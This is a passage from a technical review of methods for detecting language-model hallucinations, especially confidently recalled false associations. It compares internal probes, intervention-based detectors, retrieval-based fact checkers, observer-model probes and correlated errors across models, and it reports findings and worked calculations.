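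The relevant measure for associated hallucinations would be the AUROC on question-anchored answers alone, both true and false, because those answers mostly concern subjects the model knows well. Luo and colleagues report only the combined scores, which do not show whether their probes can detect errors that come from strong recall.

### Why a good ranking can be a poor detector

The probe ranked the Volvo candidates perfectly, but it gave the two right answers scores of only 0.465 and 0.080. A detector that accepted answers above 0.5 would have rejected both. A probe ranks well if it scores the right answer above the other candidates, but a detector has to apply the same threshold to every question.

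Suppose two questions each have one true and one false answer, and a higher score means the answer is more likely to be true.

| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Question 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The ranking is right for both questions, so K is 1. The two questions together give four pairs of a true and a false answer. The true answer to question 2 scores below the false answer to question 1, so the AUROC is 3/4. A model normally gives only one answer per question. If it gives the false answer to question 1 and the true answer to question 2, the detector will rate the false answer as more likely to be true.

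The reason is that a score can depend on both the question and the answer:

score(q, a) = u(q) + v(q, a).

Suppose a probe's score is the sum of u, which might reflect how familiar the subject is, and v, which might reflect how well the answer fits the question. u cancels out when we compare two answers to the same question, but not when we compare answers to different questions. If v is always 0.1 higher for a true answer, and u is normally distributed across questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, the ranking within each question is perfect, but the AUROC across questions is only 0.64. An AUROC of 0.92 would require a difference in v of 0.4.

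Ranking is therefore easier for a probe with a weak signal about the answer, but impossible for a probe that detects only familiarity. So a model can contain the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues measured even while probes do poorly on associated hallucinations, as Cheang and colleagues found. For familiar subjects, u is high whether the answer is true or false, and variation between questions can obscure a small difference in v.

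### Competing associations and a second candidate

A detector can remove much of this variation by comparing an answer with a second one. Tong and colleagues built such a detector based on their theory of competing associations.

The experiment on training frequency used 50 pairs of fictional people and involved further training of three models with about 3 billion parameters each. Every person appeared in 40 training sentences. Two sentences linked the person to one institution, and between two and 28 linked the person to another, depending on the "dose". The other member of the pair had the two institutions swapped. The remaining sentences contained a neutral fact.

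At test time, the prompt gave both biographies and asked which person fitted a description. One institution appeared in both biographies, so it gave no clue to the right answer. In some prompts, this was the institution that training had linked more often to the wrong person, and in others it was the other institution. The researchers measured how much more the model favoured the wrong person in the first case than in the second. The table gives the difference in average log-probability per token.

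| Model | Equal exposure | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.564 |

The effect grew with the dose in all three models, though it was small in Llama. In Ministral, the effect of 0.564 multiplied the per-token odds favouring the wrong person by about 1.8. This is good causal evidence that repetition in training can bias a model's choice even when the prompt contains all the facts it needs. But the experiment measures a shift in preference, not how many answers became false as a result.

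Another experiment tested the competition in ordinary errors. Tong and colleagues selected 91 questions that Llama-3.1-8B had got wrong, each containing one phrase that favoured the right answer and another that favoured the wrong one. Neutralising the misleading phrase raised the share of right answers from 37.9% to 52.4%, while neutralising the helpful phrase lowered it to 15.4%. Neutralising a random phrase instead left the share at 38.0%. Since the model already gave the right answer in about 38% of samples, its errors on these questions were not very stable. Associated hallucinations may often be more stable.

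The detector applies the same idea in two rounds. Tong and colleagues first measure the probability of the model's answer relative to that of the rival candidate. They neutralise each pair of neighbouring words in the prompt and record how this relative probability changes. Then they delete the most influential pair and repeat the process on the shortened prompt. A logistic regression uses the changes from both rounds, along with hidden states for the two candidates, to predict whether the original answer was correct. In a timing test, the detector needed about 74 altered prompts per question, whereas an ordinary probe needs none.

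The detector reached 0.910 on ScientistQA questions whose facts Llama knew, but it uses hidden states as well as interventions, so the interventions may not explain the whole result. The next table compares different inputs on the same kind of question. Each person's questions were all in either the training set or the test set.

| Input to the detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
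| Hidden state of the model's answer | 0.765 | 0.681 | 0.713 |
| Model's answer only, with interventions | 0.866 | 0.736 | 0.758 |
| Hidden states of both candidates, no interventions | 0.894 | 0.807 | 0.762 |
| Hidden states of both candidates, with interventions | 0.910 | 0.825 | 0.853 |

(The first row uses a small neural network, which did somewhat better for Llama than a linear probe, at 0.73. The second row's Llama figure comes from a slightly different set of questions.)

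For Llama and Mistral, most of the improvement over a single hidden state comes from including the second candidate, and the interventions add less than another 0.02. The interventions matter more for Qwen. The Llama result is some of the best evidence for a correctness signal in hidden states, because the model could recall the facts and the classifier still detected, with the question held fixed, when the model had chosen the wrong person. This agrees with the ranking results, since a classifier given both candidates can cancel out much of what depends only on the question.

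The classifier may have learned something narrower than correctness, such as which kinds of scientist the model tends to name in wrong answers. When Tong and colleagues applied detectors trained on ScientistQA to questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, those without interventions scored 0.854 for Llama but only 0.695 for Mistral and 0.627 for Qwen. With interventions, scores ranged from 0.829 to 0.896. The response to interventions seems to generalize better than the hidden states alone.

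The method is also limited because it needs two candidate answers, and most questions name none. For DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, Tong and colleagues had another language model write the rival answer. Qwen's AUROC on DROP was 0.907 with the rival answer and 0.728 without it. If the other model often wrote the right answer when Qwen's was wrong, it was supplying outside knowledge.

Tong and colleagues come closer than the other studies to testing associated hallucinations. On ScientistQA questions whose answers Llama knew according to a separate check, about 57% of its errors recurred in at least five of six samples. Many of these errors probably come from strong associations. However, the 0.910 score also includes less stable errors, and ScientistQA questions describe a person instead of naming one, so there is no subject's name to block. The score therefore doesn't show how well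 a detector would do on errors about named people that depend strongly on the subject.

The detector scored 0.949 on the whole TriviaQA set, although in 48% of Llama's errors the model strongly preferred the wrong candidate even in a knowledge check without the accompanying passage. This result may not show that the detector recognizes learned falsehoods, because the wrong candidates were distractors prepared in advance, and the classifier could have learned to tell a distractor from a genuine answer. Only 11% of the errors were persistent mistakes on facts the model knew, the type for which Tong and colleagues designed their method. Such a high score with so few of these errors suggests that something other than competing associations contributed to it.

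A more direct test would give a detector both the false and the true name for each of Cheang and colleagues' associated hallucinations. If the model never produces the true name, that name would have to come from an outside source.

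## Checks that bring in evidence from outside the model

If a model has learned the wrong name for someone's father and the right name was never in its training data, its hidden states may contain nothing that contradicts its answer. A detector then needs evidence from documents or a second model. Documents are usually safer, because a second model may have learned the same wrong name.

### Checking an answer against documents

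Most retrieval-based checkers first use a language model to split an answer into claims that make sense on their own. For example, "Barack Obama was born in Chicago in 1961 and taught law there" becomes three claims: Obama was born in Chicago, Obama was born in 1961, and Obama taught law in Chicago. The checker then searches the web or a fixed collection of documents for evidence on each claim. A language model compares each claim with the passages found and judges it supported, refuted or impossible to decide. A passage giving Honolulu as Obama's birthplace refutes the first claim, even if the original model made it confidently.

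Associated hallucinations are more common for well-known people, but this kind of check should also work better for them because they are well documented. However, a search for Obama and Chicago will also find many pages that mention both, and a careless judge may take them as support for the claim. The search may also return pages that repeat a widespread false belief.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) compares two checkers with human annotators on 786 claims from generated biographies. SAFE agreed with the annotators on 84.5% of the claims, and it took 28 minutes and cost $0.49 per response. BAFE, which relies mainly on Wikipedia and uses Google as a fallback, agreed on 89.3%, cost less than a seventh as much, and ran about four times as fast.

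Overall accuracy can hide poor performance on false claims. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 5,020 sentences from long model responses, using human verdicts on their claims. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a single search that returned ten snippets, the checker classified 79% of the sentences correctly. It accepted 94.5% of the supported sentences but caught only 16.1% of the unsupported ones. These figures imply that about 80% of the sentences were supported, so accepting every sentence would have been slightly more accurate.

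The checker did worse with longer evidence, catching 10.9% of the unsupported sentences with 20 snippets and 8.9% with extracts from full web pages. Adding a second search helped a lot. In this version, the checker judged each pair of linked entities in a sentence, rewrote the uncertain parts as new claims and searched again. It caught 52.0% of the unsupported sentences and still accepted 88.9% of the supported ones. "Unsupported" includes sentences with merely insufficient evidence, so plain contradictions about famous people may be easier to catch than these rates suggest.

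A stronger judge caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. With GPT-5.1, a version that ran the second search only for complex sentences caught 79.8% of unsupported sentences and wrongly flagged 33.0% of supported ones. If 80% of sentences are supported, fewer than 40% of its flags would be correct.

The next table compares three checkers, each with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, on 2,468 sentences that all three covered. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported sentences judged correctly and the share of unsupported sentences judged correctly.

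| Checker | Model calls per response | Searches per response | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 45 | 34 | 0.74 |
| FastFact | 23 | 5 | 0.65 |
| ElementCheck | 26 | 21 | 0.74 |

FastFact needs few searches because it relies heavily on the judge's knowledge. This saves money but gives much less protection against false associations that the judge shares with the model being checked.

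Splitting an answer into claims can also cause errors. A claim may lose context or change meaning, and *VeriFact* (2025) adds that the usual methods often miss facts that span several sentences.

Claims can be hard to judge even against authoritative sources. The system in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) compares claims with clinical guidelines and corrects those it refutes. The first drafts contained 284 confirmed hallucinations, and 32 final answers (1.7%) still had a genuine error. However, only 45 to 51% of the refuted claims were real hallucinations, and two verifiers agreed only moderately (Cohen's κ of 0.505). Most refutations concerned wording that changed a threshold or the scope of a recommendation. A wrong birthplace should be easier to judge, but none of these evaluations sorts errors by how the model produced them.

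### Probes on a model that only reads

A probe can also be used to judge another model's answers. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) gave a passage, a question and a finished answer to a second model, the observer, which generates no text. They averaged its hidden states over the answer's tokens at a middle layer, compressed the result to 512 numbers and applied logistic regression. Since the observer needs only text, the method also works on answers from commercial models whose internals are not accessible.

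They trained the probes on 15,090 human-labelled RAGTruth responses from six models and tested them on 2,700 others. The AUROC ranged from 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer to 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Averaging the larger observer's score with that of LettuceDetect, a classifier that marks unsupported spans of text, raised the AUROC to 0.924. As with other RAGTruth results, these figures partly reflect differences in hallucination rates between tasks. When the AUROC was calculated for each task and then averaged, it was 0.859 for the probe and 0.901 for the combination.

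When the researchers directly prompted the observers to judge whether an answer contained anything unsupported, the AUROC was only 0.418 to 0.728, though better prompts might narrow the gap because they used just one, untuned. Probes on the token just before the answer scored about 0.52, which makes sense because the observer did not generate the answer and has not yet processed it.

Their results also support the earlier suggestion that a stronger penalty on large weights might improve Cheang and colleagues' main probe. Linear probes on the observers' full hidden states scored 0.786 to 0.851 with a default penalty, and 0.886 to 0.900 with a penalty chosen using the training data.

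In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) gave 18 types of signal to an ensemble of classifiers. Most come from inside the reading model, such as its attention to the source document and the size of its MLP outputs, but one is the score of an existing hallucination detector. They tested seven reading models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model's best AUROC on RAGTruth was between 0.814 and 0.837, so size made little difference.

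The method did less well on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets that Singh and colleagues kept out of training. Its balanced accuracy was 0.67 to 0.70, compared with 0.75 for MiniCheck, a verifier that uses only the text. Several signals reversed direction, which the researchers attribute to longer source documents. They also report separate RAGTruth scores for the six models that wrote the responses, but they calculated these from synthetic groups because their processed data did not record which model wrote each response. The scores therefore do not show that the method works equally well for every model.

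### Support from a passage and truth about the world

Both methods test whether a passage supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. Support and truth can differ, as in these invented cases about Obama's birthplace.

| Passage | Answer | Supported? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama was born in Honolulu. | Chicago | no | no |
| Obama was born in Chicago. | Chicago | yes | no |
| Obama taught law in Chicago. | Honolulu | no | yes |
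| Obama taught law in Chicago. | Chicago | no | no |

Even a perfect detector of whether the retrieved text supports an answer would accept a false answer that repeats an error in the text, and would flag a true answer that the text doesn't support. For this reason, *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) labels claims separately for factuality and for faithfulness to the retrieved text.

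Rathmayr and colleagues' results suggest that the two signals also differ inside the observer. Probes they trained to recognise wrong answers to questions asked without a passage scored only 0.642 to 0.723 on RAGTruth, despite far more training examples. Those probes also used different layers and lower numerical precision, so the difference in labels explains only part of the gap.

An observer probe might therefore catch an associated hallucination if a search supplies the right passage, since the contradiction would be in the text. Without a passage, the probe would have to rely on what the observer has learned. Neither study tests associated hallucinations in either setting.

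### Errors that two models share

A second model is a useful check only if it hasn't learned the same false association. Models learn from much of the same web text, so shared associations are likely.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for which company made each model. When one model judged the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

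Smaller studies found the same tendency in harder material. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with each of three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. In each pairing, both models were wrong on 12 to 15 questions, and they chose the same wrong option in 50 to 71% of those cases, compared with the 27 to 38% expected from their general preferences for certain options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

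These rates probably overstate the overlap in free-form answers. Multiple-choice questions offer every model the same tempting wrong option, and a faulty answer key makes models that answered correctly appear to share an error. As described earlier, Llama, Gemma and Mistral shared few of their errors on questions all three could answer. Models may share learned falsehoods more often than they share errors of that kind, but none of these studies measures the overlap for associated hallucinations.

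A small calculation shows why the overlap matters. Suppose the first model produces 100 associated hallucinations, and a second model would catch 80 of them if its mistakes were independent. Now suppose it shares half of the false associations, always accepts the answers they produce, and still catches 80% of the others. It then catches

50 × 0 + 50 × 0.80 = 40

of the 100 errors, half as many as before. In general, if it shares a fraction s of the associations, it catches 0.80 × (1 − s) of the errors.

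Adding a third model helps only if it has different gaps. If its mistakes are independent, it would catch 80% of the remaining 20 errors, for a total of 96. If it shares 50 associations with the other two, the total is 50 × 0.96 = 48, and adding more such models could never raise it above 50. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges whose errors are correlated. This weighting would make agreement less misleading, but it cannot supply a fact that all the judges lack.

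### Deciding which answers to check

Searches are slow and expensive, so developers have a reason to check only some answers. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) built a checker that uses the judge's confidence to decide whether to search. It first measures how strongly the judge favours "true" or "false". Then it has the judge explain the claim twice, once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false, and measures how much the explanations contradict each other. If the judge is certain and its explanations agree, the checker accepts the verdict without a search.

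With GPT-4o on HoVER, a set of claims that require several facts, this method had an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 0.76 for false claims, compared with 0.66 to 0.68 for the two best competing checkers. But overall scores do not show how many false claims the judge assessed without searching. A judge that strongly associates Obama with Chicago could give a verdict with high certainty and consistent explanations, and so never run a search.

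Confident errors are common enough to matter. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five instruction-tuned models on 22,267 factual questions. The models gave wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 on 2.5 to 9.3% of the questions. A system that skipped outside checks for all answers at or above that level would let through about 5 to 16% of the errors, and about 11 to 26% of the unchecked answers would be wrong. Sampling again would often not help, since 68% of these errors recurred with the same false name. Many were about moderately obscure subjects, so not all of them are associated hallucinations. *OSCAR* (2026) reports that 9 to 20% of one model's hallucinations showed no disagreement between parallel runs.

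In the earlier example based on Cheang and colleagues' figures, 100 answers about the most viewed people included 52 correct answers, 14 associated hallucinations and 34 unassociated ones. Suppose the budget covers checking the 50 answers with the lowest token probability, and 30 of these are unassociated hallucinations. Token probability doesn't separate associated hallucinations from correct answers, so the other 20 checks would include about 20 × 14/66 ≈ 4 associated hallucinations. If the checker catches 80% of the errors it receives, about 10 unassociated and 11 associated hallucinations would remain. Associated hallucinations would make up about half of the remaining errors, up from 29% before checking.

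Using a probe instead of token probability to choose the answers would help somewhat but still miss many associated hallucinations. Combining the two scores may work better where both are available. Rathmayr and colleagues found that sending only uncertain cases to their probe raised the AUROC by 0.019 to 0.029 over the text classifier alone, but lowered the best F1 score. Averaging both scores for every answer raised the AUROC by up to 0.060. But both detectors need a passage, so the search has to come first.

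Probes work best on obscure subjects, where documents may be scarce, while searches should work best on well-known ones. A high probe score can therefore trigger a search or a refusal, but answers with low scores should still be checked when a mistake would have serious consequences. Developers could also have people verify a random sample of the answers that skipped the check. If 11% of those answers were wrong, a sample of 300 would estimate the rate to within about 3.5 percentage points.
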